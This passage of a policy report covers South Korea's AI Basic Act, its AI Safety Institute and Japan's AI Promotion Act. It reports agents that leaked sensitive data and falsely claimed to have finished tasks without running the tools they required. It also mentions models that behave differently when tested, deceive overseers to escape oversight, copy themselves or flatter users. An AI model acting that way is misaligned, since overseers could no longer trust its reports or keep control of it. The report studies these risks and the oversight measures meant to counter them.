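The 40-trillion-token model is only 4 percent below the threshold, and the rule is not that precise. It leaves out some operations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, it counts only those parameters. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes draft guidelines of September 2025 that let developers measure compute by theoretical calculation, statistical estimation or hardware logs. Two of these methods could place a model near the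 threshold on opposite sides of it.

Some English summaries, including Eichen's and Lee's, wrongly describe the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second. The decree instead counts the total operations used in training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations per second would take about 100 billion chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second, so Article 32 would apply to nobody if the summaries were right.

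The article covers a model only if it meets the compute threshold and two other conditions set by the decree. The model must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. A developer whose model is above the threshold can therefore argue that the model is no longer state of the art or is not dangerous enough. The article does not cover a model below the threshold, even if it is dangerous.

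No Korean model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Park wrote in early 2026. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶, and calls them speculative. The number of models above the threshold has probably grown since, but these estimates come from outsiders and cover only one of the three conditions. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of MSIT declaring that a model qualifies, or of a developer submitting safety results under Article 32. The ministry has little occasion to make such a declaration because the confirmation procedure in Article 33 covers only high-impact AI.

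If MSIT's own frontier programme produces a Korean model above the threshold, the ministry would have to supervise the safety of a model it had commissioned, which could become awkward.

### What Article 32 asks for, and how much of it concerns alignment

The article requires developers of high-performance AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to have a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents. They must also submit the results to MSIT.

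A guideline that MSIT assigned to K-AISI sets out a regular procedure for this. According to Eichen, developers look for risks in published research, past incidents and red-team tests, and update their findings every quarter. Risk assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams, but can work for the same company. Managers approve measures to reduce each risk, with more senior approval for more serious risks, and the assessors then check whether the measures worked. The developer sends MSIT its documents within three months of establishing that the model qualifies, and again within a month if a change makes the model riskier or new risks emerge.

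The developer must alert MSIT within 24 hours of learning of a safety incident, send a first report within seven days, and report on the resolution within 15. Incidents include harmful or illegal output, leaks of personal data, major malfunctions or loss of control, and physical or social harm.

Very little of this is specific to alignment. With a few words changed, the Act's two duties could apply to other hazardous industries, such as chemical manufacturing. The guidelines address alignment more directly in two places. They cover red teaming, which can reveal that a model pursues something its developer did not intend, and they list "loss of control" among the incidents. The 24-hour rule may be the most useful part for alignment, because a government would learn quickly that a developer had lost control of a system, provided the developer noticed and described the event in those terms.

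These duties omit several things that alignment researchers worry about. Developers do not have to test whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, although such behavior would undermine the red teaming. They do not have to stop training or withhold a model, however dangerous it is, and no official has to approve a release. A company could document a serious risk, record what it did to reduce it, and go ahead. According to Eichen, the explicit duty to build an emergency stop applies to developers of high-impact AI. A company that makes fully automated hiring software has to build one, but for a frontier developer it is at most one option for reducing risk.

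The Act's definition of a developer covers only those who develop AI *and provide it*, which leaves another gap. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, though a loss of control could begin with such a model.

One advantage of the general wording is that a developer that took "risks throughout the entire lifecycle" seriously would have to consider misalignment. Article 32 also lets the minister specify by notice how developers must carry out their duties, so MSIT could demand tests for deception or resistance to shutdown without a new law from the Assembly. For now, Article 32 is a general risk management rule that covers loss of control only incidentally.

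### Enforcement, and the year without fines

MSIT can investigate when it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. Its officials can inspect premises, examine records and demand data, and the minister can then order a company to stop or correct what it is doing. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists which sanctions apply to which breaches, and a fine is often not the first step.

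| Breach | What MSIT can do |
|---|---|
| No advance notice that a product uses generative or high-impact AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| No domestic representative | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| No label on AI output or a deepfake | Issue an order, and fine the company if it disobeys |
| Article 32 safety duties not met, or results not submitted | Issue an order, and fine the company if it disobeys |
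| Article 34 duties on high-impact AI not met | Issue an order, and fine the company if it disobeys |
| No impact assessment | Nothing |

A frontier developer that ignored Article 32 would therefore risk a fine only if it also ignored an order. For a company at the 1-trillion-won revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of a year's revenue. Lee compares this maximum with the EU AI Act's, 35 million euros, and argues that the Korean fine means little to medium-sized and large companies. An order to suspend a service, or bad publicity, could cost a company far more than the fine.

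MSIT is also delaying enforcement. During a grace period of at least one year, it will investigate and fine only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or violations of human rights. Routine fines could begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry has set no end date for the grace period and had not announced an extension by early December 2026.

Law firms disagree about whether the grace period covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim list them among the measures MSIT has deferred, while Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue them. The disagreement seems to be about practice more than law, because the grace period is a ministry policy that did not amend the Act. The Act's duties have applied since January 2026, and the ministry still has the power to enforce them.

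### Complaints from startups and civic groups

Startups complain that they cannot tell what the law requires. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, cited by Lee, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI startups said they were not ready to comply. The government had not yet issued the final decree and guidelines, so the figure partly reflects that delay. Some also object to the Act's design, which puts the same documentation duties on a five-person company as on a conglomerate. Park adds that MSIT's reading of "AI-using operator" burdens startups that resell AI and benefits their customers, which are often larger.

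The guidelines have not ended the confusion. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, complained that it was still unclear who owed which duties, 김 of ZDNet Korea reported on 16 November 2026.

Civic groups think the Act protects people too little. The progressive lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy were among the groups that campaigned for an EU-style law with a list of banned uses, but the Act has no such list. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, November 2025) reported that civic groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would harm competitiveness. The National Human Rights Commission opposed delaying the Act and warned that the decree's vagueness would leave loopholes.

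MSIT responds to industry by citing its principle of minimum regulation, the grace period, a help desk where companies can ask about their own cases, and the small number of systems that count as high-impact. This is a reasonable answer for most companies with a simple chatbot, which have little to do beyond notices and labels. It is less useful to a company unsure whether its product is high-impact, because MSIT's confirmation would not bind a court.

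The same answer strengthens the civic groups' case, because the protections benefit hardly anyone if very few systems are high-impact. MSIT's guidelines recommend that companies consider affected people as well as users, but Park finds no basis for this in the Act, so a job applicant could not easily rely on it. The ministry has in effect conceded that the law needs work by planning a task force, beginning in February 2026, to review the Act and its guidelines, according to a law-firm note published by Chambers.

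The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, has also instructed MSIT to amend the Act to protect "affected persons" instead of "users", and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. These changes would meet the civic groups' central objection and some of the startups' complaints about vagueness. They would also bring back the problem MSIT was trying to avoid, because employers, hospitals and banks that use AI could then have their own duties.

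Large American companies have been less unhappy. Their lobby group BSA asked South Korea not to require outside certification and to clarify who is responsible for what. Park says the government weighed such views carefully because of the alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reports that by October 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was praising the country's emphasis on guidance over punishment as a reference for other governments. Praise from a company the Act regulates suggests that the law has been easy to comply with in its first year, but it is not evidence that the law makes AI safer.

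Criticism of Article 32 is narrower. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, calls the Act's regulatory triggers blunt. It argues that training compute predicts risk poorly and that K-AISI should test models in use instead. Park also wants the government to reconsider the threshold, and finds the safety guideline too broad and ambiguous. Unlike a compute threshold, however, testing requires access to the models and people able to test them.

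### The amendments in force and the nine bills

The Assembly amended the Act at the end of December 2025. Some of the changes took effect with the Act in January 2026, and the rest on 21 July. The changes mostly promote the use of AI. Public bodies must now give priority to AI products and services in procurement, the state can help people pay for AI services, and universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with MSIT's permission. The government can also draw on a state venture fund to support AI startups.

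The amendments extend the idea of vulnerability beyond disabled and older people. The draft decree described by Shin & Kim in May added jobseekers, women returning to work after a career break, farmers, fishers and employees of small companies outside the capital region, on the ground that people who cannot afford powerful AI may fall behind. None of these changes affects frontier developers' duties.

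Members of the Assembly filed nine further bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues filed the one that would matter most to frontier developers. It would let the state designate and manage "high-risk AI models" that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that powerful new models have made such threats real and that the Act has no separate system for dealing with them.

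Under Article 32, developers decide whether their own models meet the decree's three conditions, whereas Kim Sung-won's bill would let the state designate a model because of the danger it poses. The bill's stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure and the public from cyberattacks, so it mainly addresses the misuse of models. The state could also designate a model that was dangerous because its developer could not control it, if officials could recognise one.

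Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party and eleven colleagues filed a bill on 25 June about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The bill would require companies to set limits on an agent's permissions in advance, and to manage the risks of security failures and malfunctions when it connects to outside systems. For example, an agent that books travel might be allowed to use a calendar and a payment card but not to read a company's files.

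This comes closer to alignment than anything in Article 32. Limits on permissions restrict the damage an agent can do if it has the wrong goals, though they do not correct those goals. They also work whether the failure comes from a bad instruction, an attack or a goal that nobody intended. Their effectiveness would depend on whether they hold against a capable agent that looks for ways around them, and on how freely companies grant permissions to make agents useful.

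Some of the other bills would tighten the Act and others would loosen it. Chae Hyun-il's would require public bodies to run security checks before using AI. Jeon Jong-deok's would classify AI that strongly influences job assignments and personnel decisions as high-impact, which would address one of the civic groups' complaints. Kim Woo-young's would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. Ahn Cheol-soo's would make developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service providers responsible for visible ones. Lee Hun-ki's would state in law that companies may train AI on non-personal data. Another bill would add children and teenagers to the vulnerable groups.

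On 7 August, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and seven were with the Assembly's science committee. By early December, there was no public record that any of them had passed, or that the committee had voted on Kim Sung-won's or Kim Hyun's.

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. This favours Kim Hyun's approach of adding rules on agents to the existing Act. Defence and security, which the Act exempts, will get a separate law, so it is less clear what the decision means for Kim Sung-won's bill, which would use the Act to deal with threats to national security.

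Ten days later, Kang extended this criticism of the Act to AI agents. 김 reported that South Korea lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible and compensating victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident. Kim Hyun's bill, as reported, aims to prevent such accidents and would not solve that problem.

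## What does South Korea's AI Safety Institute do?

K-AISI tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises the government and companies on AI safety, and represents South Korea among the world's safety institutes. It tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, all after their release, and has published results for only a few. It cannot demand access to a model or stop a company from releasing one.

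### A small institute inside a state laboratory

K-AISI opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It is part of ETRI, which handles its recruitment. Its director is Kim Myuhng-ju, and it has sections for policy and cooperation, evaluation, and research.

Korea AISI's policy work goes well beyond frontier models. Its *AI Safety Policy* lists advising companies on foreign regulations and certification, studying how AI affects jobs and the environment, and analyzing the weaknesses AI creates in national infrastructure. The institute also wants to help Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad, according to its *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*. It may therefore both test and advise the same Korean developer, which is a good reason for outsiders to want to see the test results.

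In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly, obtained figures on the institute's resources from MSIT and K-AISI. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports that the evaluation section had seven people, six who tested models and one who worked on law and norms. The institute's budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won (about $6 million). Kim had told an interviewer in October 2025 that funding would rise sharply in 2026, so this figure includes the increase.

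| Country | Staff, September 2026 | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 billion won |
| Britain | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | About 121.6 billion won |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | About 23.2 billion won |
| Japan | 31, with plans for 60 in 2026 and 200 in the long term | More than 80 billion won, after a supplementary budget |

K-AISI is larger than the staff column suggests, because the Korean figure leaves out the policy and research sections, while the British total covers everyone. About 30 K-AISI researchers attended a workshop in January 2026, so the whole institute may be about as large as its American and Japanese counterparts were in September. Britain also spends almost 14 times as much money, a gap that is harder to attribute to differences in counting.

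K-AISI also had only five GPU servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office thought these were too few to properly test models with trillions of parameters. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory. A common type of server has eight processors with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes, so just loading the model would take four of them. A closed model runs on its developer's computers instead, but the developer decides how much the testers can see.

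Lee wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act so that K-AISI is legally independent and controls its own budget and hiring. That would probably help the institute recruit, but would not give it access to more models.

### Its role under the AI Basic Act

Article 12 of the Act lets the science minister run an AI safety institute, whose tasks are mostly research and international cooperation. One task is to support the duties on high-performance AI in Article 32, and K-AISI wrote the guideline for those duties. But the Act does not require developers to let the institute test anything.

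mt.co.kr's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for inspecting a model before its release. MSIT did not say whether it would create one. Britain's institute had received OpenAI's latest model early and tested it on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-stage attack that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. K-AISI could run a similar test only after the model's public release, when criminals could also have access to it.

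Kim accepts part of this arrangement. In 김's November 2026 interview, Kim said that the institute supplies evidence, while companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its functions. But Kim also said that the main unsolved problem is getting access to unreleased models, and that companies do not give an institute access merely because it wants to run a test. An agreement with OpenAI in June had evidently not solved this problem.

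Kim's larger ambition is for South Korea to test American and Chinese models if the two countries ever need a third party to do it. In *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), Kim called this a hope for now, because South Korea would first need frontier technology and stronger evaluation skills.

### What the evaluations have found

K-AISI tests whether a model would help with a cyberattack or supply dangerous biological information, and whether users can get around its safeguards. It also tests how AI agents behave when they act on their own. Results can differ between Korean and English, so a model that scores well abroad may not be as safe for Korean users.

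Agents are making this work more demanding. Kim told 김 that a fixed list of questions cannot show what an agent will do, so testers have to put it in a virtual environment and watch it use tools to finish a task. In a cybersecurity test, testers follow the agent as it finds a weakness, gets into a system and reaches its target, instead of giving it separate puzzles. They need to repeat these long runs many times, which is difficult with five servers.

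The first public result was for Kanana Essence 1.5, a multimodal model from the Korean company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that it scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. The Meta and Mistral models dated from mid-2024, about a year and a half before the announcement, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Kanana compared with its contemporaries.

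In May 2026 the institute published its list of 42 Korean and foreign models, with the areas it had tested but no scores. 이 (2026) writes in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* that people in the industry suspected a political reason for withholding the scores. Scores would have shown how far the models in MSIT's own national contest, which K-AISI also tests, lagged behind those of the large American companies. MSIT defended the decision by saying that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, mt.co.kr reported. That is true of most countries, but the American centre published an evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

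K-AISI's first detailed report came out on 15 June 2026 and covers a joint test with Singapore's institute of whether AI agents leak data. The agents received ordinary instructions, with no attacker involved. Some looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive information through poor judgement, and agents that did the task well did not reliably handle the data carefully. Some also reported finishing a job without running the tools it required.

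These findings bear more directly on alignment than anything else K-AISI has published about a model, because the agents went wrong while doing normal work. They do not establish that any agent meant to deceive, since an agent can also falsely claim to have finished because it hallucinated. The report calls the models A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent cannot tell which one to avoid. Kim has promised to publish as much as possible from now on unless the developer refuses, though some names may stay hidden.

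K-AISI has also taken part in checks at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI into use. This is consistent with MSIT's statement that no evaluation has come before a model's release, because an organisation can test a service before launch even if the underlying model is already public.

### Weapons misuse and the AI Risk Map

The institute's closest work with the United States is on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, mainly the danger that someone could use a model to help make a weapon. Testing for this requires specialists in both weapons and AI, and the American national laboratories have them.

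From 25 to 28 August 2025, K-AISI met researchers from two of these laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, at a workshop in Livermore, California, supported by the US State Department. According to K-AISI's *미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력* (2025), the participants compared evaluation methods and practised red teaming. They also discussed research on translation, to which a Korean institute can contribute because safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages.

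They planned to meet again in South Korea in November, but the second workshop took place in Pangyo from 26 to 29 January 2026. Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) reports 11 American participants, including staff from the State Department and the American AI centre. The workshop participants concentrated on biology. Korea AISI presented its tests of agents in closed environments, its software for running many tests at once and a method for generating test questions automatically. The group also visited the Agency for Defense Development, South Korea's military research body.

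K-AISI described these as exchanges of methods and has not announced any test results from them. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for the 42 models, because a detailed account of where a safeguard fails could help the people it is meant to stop. But it also leaves the public with no way to judge how much the institute has learned.

At Pangyo the institute also introduced its AI Risk Map, which sorts risks by their cause, the stage at which they arise and the people or systems involved. For example, a model might reveal medical records because its developer trained it on them carelessly, or because an attacker tricked it after release. The map would classify these cases differently even though the harm is the same, and a regulator would need different rules to prevent them.

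K-AISI began discussing the map in July 2025 with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and showed its progress to IST in Washington that November. The two plan to jointly map risks to national security. In *Putting Research into Policy Action*, published on 1 December 2025, IST said it expected the map to come out "soon", but a year later there was no clear public record of a finished version.

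### Forecasts made from news stories

K-AISI publishes an AI Safety Forecast Report every quarter. Its *AI Safety Forecasting Methodology* (2025) presents the series as a way to identify emerging risks. For the first *AI Safety Forecast Report*, in August 2025, Jang, Choi and colleagues extracted 249 keywords, along with 970 links between them, from 98 news articles that specialists with doctorates had chosen. For the second, Jang and colleagues used 125 articles, 232 keywords and 849 links.

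The researchers then measure how central each keyword is in the network, in three ways:

- **Weighted degree** adds up the strengths of a keyword's links. If links are counted by shared articles, and "regulation" appears with "EU" in six articles and with "risk" in four, those two links give it a score of 10.
- **Eigenvector centrality** gives more credit for links to keywords that are themselves central. Each keyword's score xᵢ satisfies λxᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between keywords i and j, and λ is a constant for the whole network.
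- **Betweenness centrality** measures how often a keyword lies on the shortest path between two others. A word that connects stories about diplomacy with stories about software testing would score highly.

A group of experts considers the leading keywords in terms of policy, industry and geopolitics, and uses this analysis to write three scenarios. The scenarios in the first issue were the spread of formal rules, safety frameworks led by companies, and a turn to national security driven by rivalry between states.

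The leading keyword was "risk" in the first issue, "United States" in the second, "regulation" in the third and "governance" in the fourth. In the fifth, from September 2026, AI safety institutes ranked first and Anthropic second on all three measures. K-AISI took this as a sign that attention was moving to the bodies that put AI safety into practice. It also warned, in its notice of the fifth issue, that the ranking reflects its own interests and the news it monitors.

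That warning is more important than the ranking. Staff at a safety institute chose articles about AI safety and found that safety institutes were prominent in them. Even with a better sample, the method would measure what journalists write about, so a danger they neglected would score near zero. The third issue also treated the institutes' high betweenness score as evidence that they are a hub connecting policy, technical expertise and international cooperation. But the score describes a word's position in a set of articles, and an institute could be in the news constantly without influencing anyone.

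The scenarios are also hard to check afterwards, because K-AISI's summaries give no probabilities and its notice of the fourth issue describes that issue's three scenarios as overlapping. One of the three deals with how autonomous systems behave over long periods, which is an alignment question. The reports are useful as a digest of the policy debate, but they barely qualify as forecasts.

### Alignment on the agenda, and the turn to security

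Korea AISI's *AI Safety Research* describes a much wider programme than this output suggests. It covers bias, explainability, cybersecurity, deepfake detection and long-term risks from more general AI. The planned work on long-term risks includes "alignment research to ensure AI systems operate in accordance with human values" and strategies for coexistence.

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* lists models that could escape human oversight through deception, or copy themselves without permission, among the risks that need national attention. The wording closely follows the statement that ministers adopted at the 2024 Seoul summit, so the institute took its description of loss of control from an international text that South Korea had helped to negotiate.

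The institute has published little on the alignment part of the agenda. The joint test with Singapore touches on it, and ETRI has produced a survey of the subject. There is no public record of a K-AISI project on, for example, detecting hidden goals or training a model not to deceive. Korea AISI's *AISI Career* lists skills in evaluation, policy, red teaming and machine learning, including reinforcement learning, but not alignment. With six technical evaluators, the institute may have prioritized work it could finish.

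In October 2025, K-AISI's director, Kim, offered another explanation, saying that the world's safety institutes were moving from theoretical threats posed by foundation models to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). This was a fair description, since the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names that year and K-AISI had just returned from Livermore. But Kim was describing institutes in general, and K-AISI's agenda still includes research on long-term risk.

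Kim's emphasis has since changed again. In a lecture on 9 September 2026, reported by 연 (2026) in *"몇 명 죽어야 뉴스 나올까"*, Kim called the collapse of public trust a national risk and talked about crime, biased grading and users who develop delusions. Kim also argued that a chatbot that flatters its user can become a threat to other people. Many alignment researchers would see flattery as part of their subject, since a model may learn to flatter when its training rewards it for pleasing people.

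By November, Kim was mainly worried about agents causing harm that no one intended. Kim told 김 that a person should approve any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money. Kim also said that a second AI should monitor the agent as it works, and that companies should keep logs so investigators can find out why it acted as it did. These measures, like the permission limits in Kim Hyun's AI agent bill, are closer to the agenda's concern with loss of control than the October 2025 statement was.

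The institute's next projects are more practical than the agenda. On 12 November, the institute and MSIT launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and dangers. The institute plans to open a website for complaints from the public as early as the beginning of 2027. It also wants a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. This project could help alignment research the most, because researchers could let an agent misbehave there without endangering other systems. In November, the facility was still only a request to the government.

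## Why does Japan's AI law carry no penalties, and what works in their place?

When the Japanese government drafted the AI Promotion Act, it worried more about the country falling behind in AI than about companies misbehaving, and it expected existing laws to handle most harms from AI. The Act therefore relies on investigations, guidelines and advice. These do little to constrain companies that choose not to cooperate, and in November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would add penalties, but only for providers of the most capable AI.

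### A law addressed mainly to the government

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. Its purpose is to promote AI research and use, and so improve the economy and people's lives. The government's English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles, most of which give the state tasks such as supporting research, sharing computing facilities and training specialists. The Act also creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every other minister joins.

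Only three articles of the Act set out duties for anyone outside government. Research institutes should "endeavor" to study AI and spread their results, and citizens should try to understand it better. Under Article 7, which is firmer, companies that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures, but the Act attaches no consequence to refusing.

This design follows the advice of an expert group, AI制度研究会, which began meeting in July 2024 and issued its interim report in February 2025. The group recommended combining laws with guidelines and leaving specific harms to each sector's existing laws. It also advised the government to keep studying whether to add rules.

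The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives two reasons for the Act: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many of its people are anxious about the technology. The expert group treated these as one problem and argued that Japan should make AI more transparent and better run so that people develop and use more of it.

The same document describes the goal as 最もAIを開発・活用しやすい国, "the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI". In English this became "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI" in Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, and later "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Japanese wording makes it easier to see why officials left out penalties, since fines would make AI harder to develop and use.

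### Article 16 and the request to X

Article 16 is the nearest thing in the Act to an enforcement power. The government uses it to collect information on AI trends at home and abroad, and to analyse cases where someone infringed citizens' rights by developing or using AI for "wrongful purposes" or by "inappropriate methods". It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures", though that phrase does not create a power to fine anyone. Following official guidance is voluntary under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, and officials are not allowed to punish a company for declining.

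The government's response to X, the social network that carries the chatbot Grok, shows how this works. Users were making sexualised images with Grok, which harmed people's rights. Officials sent X written questions about how it prevented AI images from violating people's privacy and their rights over their own likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). The Cabinet Office also asked for immediate improvements. Article 16 allows these steps, though press reports from January 2026 do not give it as the legal basis.

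On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said X had not responded (Reuters, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, 2026). Onoda promised to look at "all possible options, including legal measures" if nothing improved.

The government could have used X's answers to advise the company, warn the public or propose a new law. Without them, it could do little more under the Act than ask again and complain publicly. The Act gave it no power to demand documents, inspect X's offices, order a change to Grok or block the service.

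Grok did change, but probably not because of Japan. *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (The Star, 2026) reports that its developer, xAI, announced new limits on editing pictures of real people on 14 January, two days before Onoda's warning. By then the British regulator Ofcom (2026) had opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which carries heavy fines, and it kept the investigation open after the change. On 16 January California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, citing criminal and civil law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The Philippines restricted access to Grok and lifted the restriction on 21 January (Digital Policy Alert, *Department of Information and Communications Technology investigation into xAI*, 2026). It is hard to say which government influenced xAI, but Japan's request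 is not the most likely cause because it had no penalty behind it.

X's silence may not have been unusual. 春夏冬 reports that in November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group wrote that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16. The group did not name the companies or the investigations, so it is unclear whether X is among them.

The wording of Article 16 is also weak on alignment, because it ties harm to a person's bad purpose or poor method. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's files while its developer and user are both behaving sensibly, officials would have to argue that the method was "inappropriate" simply because it went wrong. They could still study the case as part of a trend, but the drafters evidently had misuse in mind, since the Act's examples of harm are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

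### Guidelines, existing laws and government purchasing

Several other instruments surround the Act, and some of them do have force.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | What happens if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of 19 December 2025, under Article 13 of the Act | Everyone who researches, develops or uses AI | Nothing directly |
| AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2, March 2026 | Companies that develop, provide or use AI | Nothing directly |
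| Criminal, civil and sector laws | Anyone they cover | Prosecution, damages or action by a regulator |
| Procurement rules | Companies that sell AI to the state | They may lose the sale |
| AI Basic Plan | Ministries and agencies | Pressure from the prime minister and cabinet |

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. The expert group had in mind the norms of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary framework. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025. METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications publish the AI Guidelines for Business, which are older than the Act and more practical.

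The ministries are already revising the business guidelines. A working group has been reviewing the section on AI risks since August 2026, and over three meetings it has moved from listing risks to classifying them. But it has not made its secretariat's papers public for any of the three meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). This is an odd way to prepare voluntary guidance, because companies are more likely to follow advice when they can see the reasons for it.

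The Cabinet Office presents the Act as an addition to the Penal Code and sector laws, which do carry penalties. For example, someone who spreads a faked sexual image of another person can be prosecuted for defamation. The victim can also sue under Article 709 of the Civil Code, which makes people pay for harm they cause intentionally or negligently. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer is liable under the Product Liability Act, as Legal 500 explains in its guide to Japanese AI law.

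The voluntary guidelines could matter in such lawsuits. A court deciding whether a company was negligent might use them to judge what a careful company would have done. A company that ignored them would then have to pay damages, but only after someone had suffered harm, sued and won.

Japan is willing to use penalties in AI policy. In 2026 it amended its privacy law so that companies can share personal data without consent for AI development that counts as compiling statistics. The same amendment introduced penalties for companies that break the conditions, according to the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). The state was giving companies a permission they wanted and could attach penalties to it. The AI Promotion Act calls for cooperation but grants no comparable permission that a company could lose.

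The government can also influence AI companies through what it buys. Japan has made GENAI, its own generative AI service, available to 180,000 government employees, and the Cabinet Office wants the state to set an example by buying safe and trustworthy AI. Suppliers who want government contracts have a reason to meet the state's conditions, but a developer that earns its money from consumers can ignore them.

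### From the first Basic Plan to the second

Article 18 of the Act requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan, which sets tasks for ministries. The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025, with the theme of "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI". In it, the government presented AI as a remedy for a shrinking population, low domestic investment and stagnant wages, and urged people to try AI, starting with officials.

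On 19 December, before the cabinet had approved the AI Basic Plan, Prime Minister Takaichi told Onoda to expand it by the following summer with investment targets, institutional reform, training and a data strategy, according to 内閣府's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). Security became more prominent in the revision after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that by June the draft highlighted AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models like Mythos in mind.

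The second plan, from July 2026, sets more ambitious goals for using AI than the first and expresses more concern about its risks. It calls for "AI Transformation", in which every organisation redesigns its decisions and operations on the assumption that AI will take part. Much of the new text concerns AI agents, which the plan calls "agentic AI". The Cabinet Office warns of cyberattacks that agents carry out on their own, uncertainty over who is responsible, and chains of malfunctions that cause large failures. But it also wants ministries to introduce agents, and plans rules for doing so.

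"Highly capable frontier AI" could help attackers find unknown weaknesses in software, so under the plan the government would use such models to find those weaknesses first, in its own systems and in critical infrastructure.

The plan calls its method "responsible agile governance". Officials plan a measure, carry it out, check the results and adjust it. The Cabinet Office calls this a "perpetual beta", a term for software that its makers never declare finished. Officials are supposed to combine institutional, technical and organisational responses. If a city office used an AI agent to order supplies, for instance, the institutional response would be to decide who is accountable for a mistaken order, the technical response would be to build a spending limit into the agent, and the organisational response would be to have staff track errors and learn from them.

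The weak point is checking, because officials can adjust a measure only if they know what is going wrong, and developers hold much of that knowledge for the most capable models. Article 16 lets the government request this information but not compel developers to provide it. The second plan promises "more agile" investigations, which would help more when officials are slow than when companies are unwilling to cooperate. It also promises to expand J-AISI and to "proactively and continuously review" AI rules, including the Act itself.

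*人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), from the business association 新経済連盟, protested that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft plan and asked for about a month. It said that the consultation on the Article 13 guidelines had been similar. Rushing businesses in this way could weaken the voluntary cooperation the government depends on.

### The government drafts penalties

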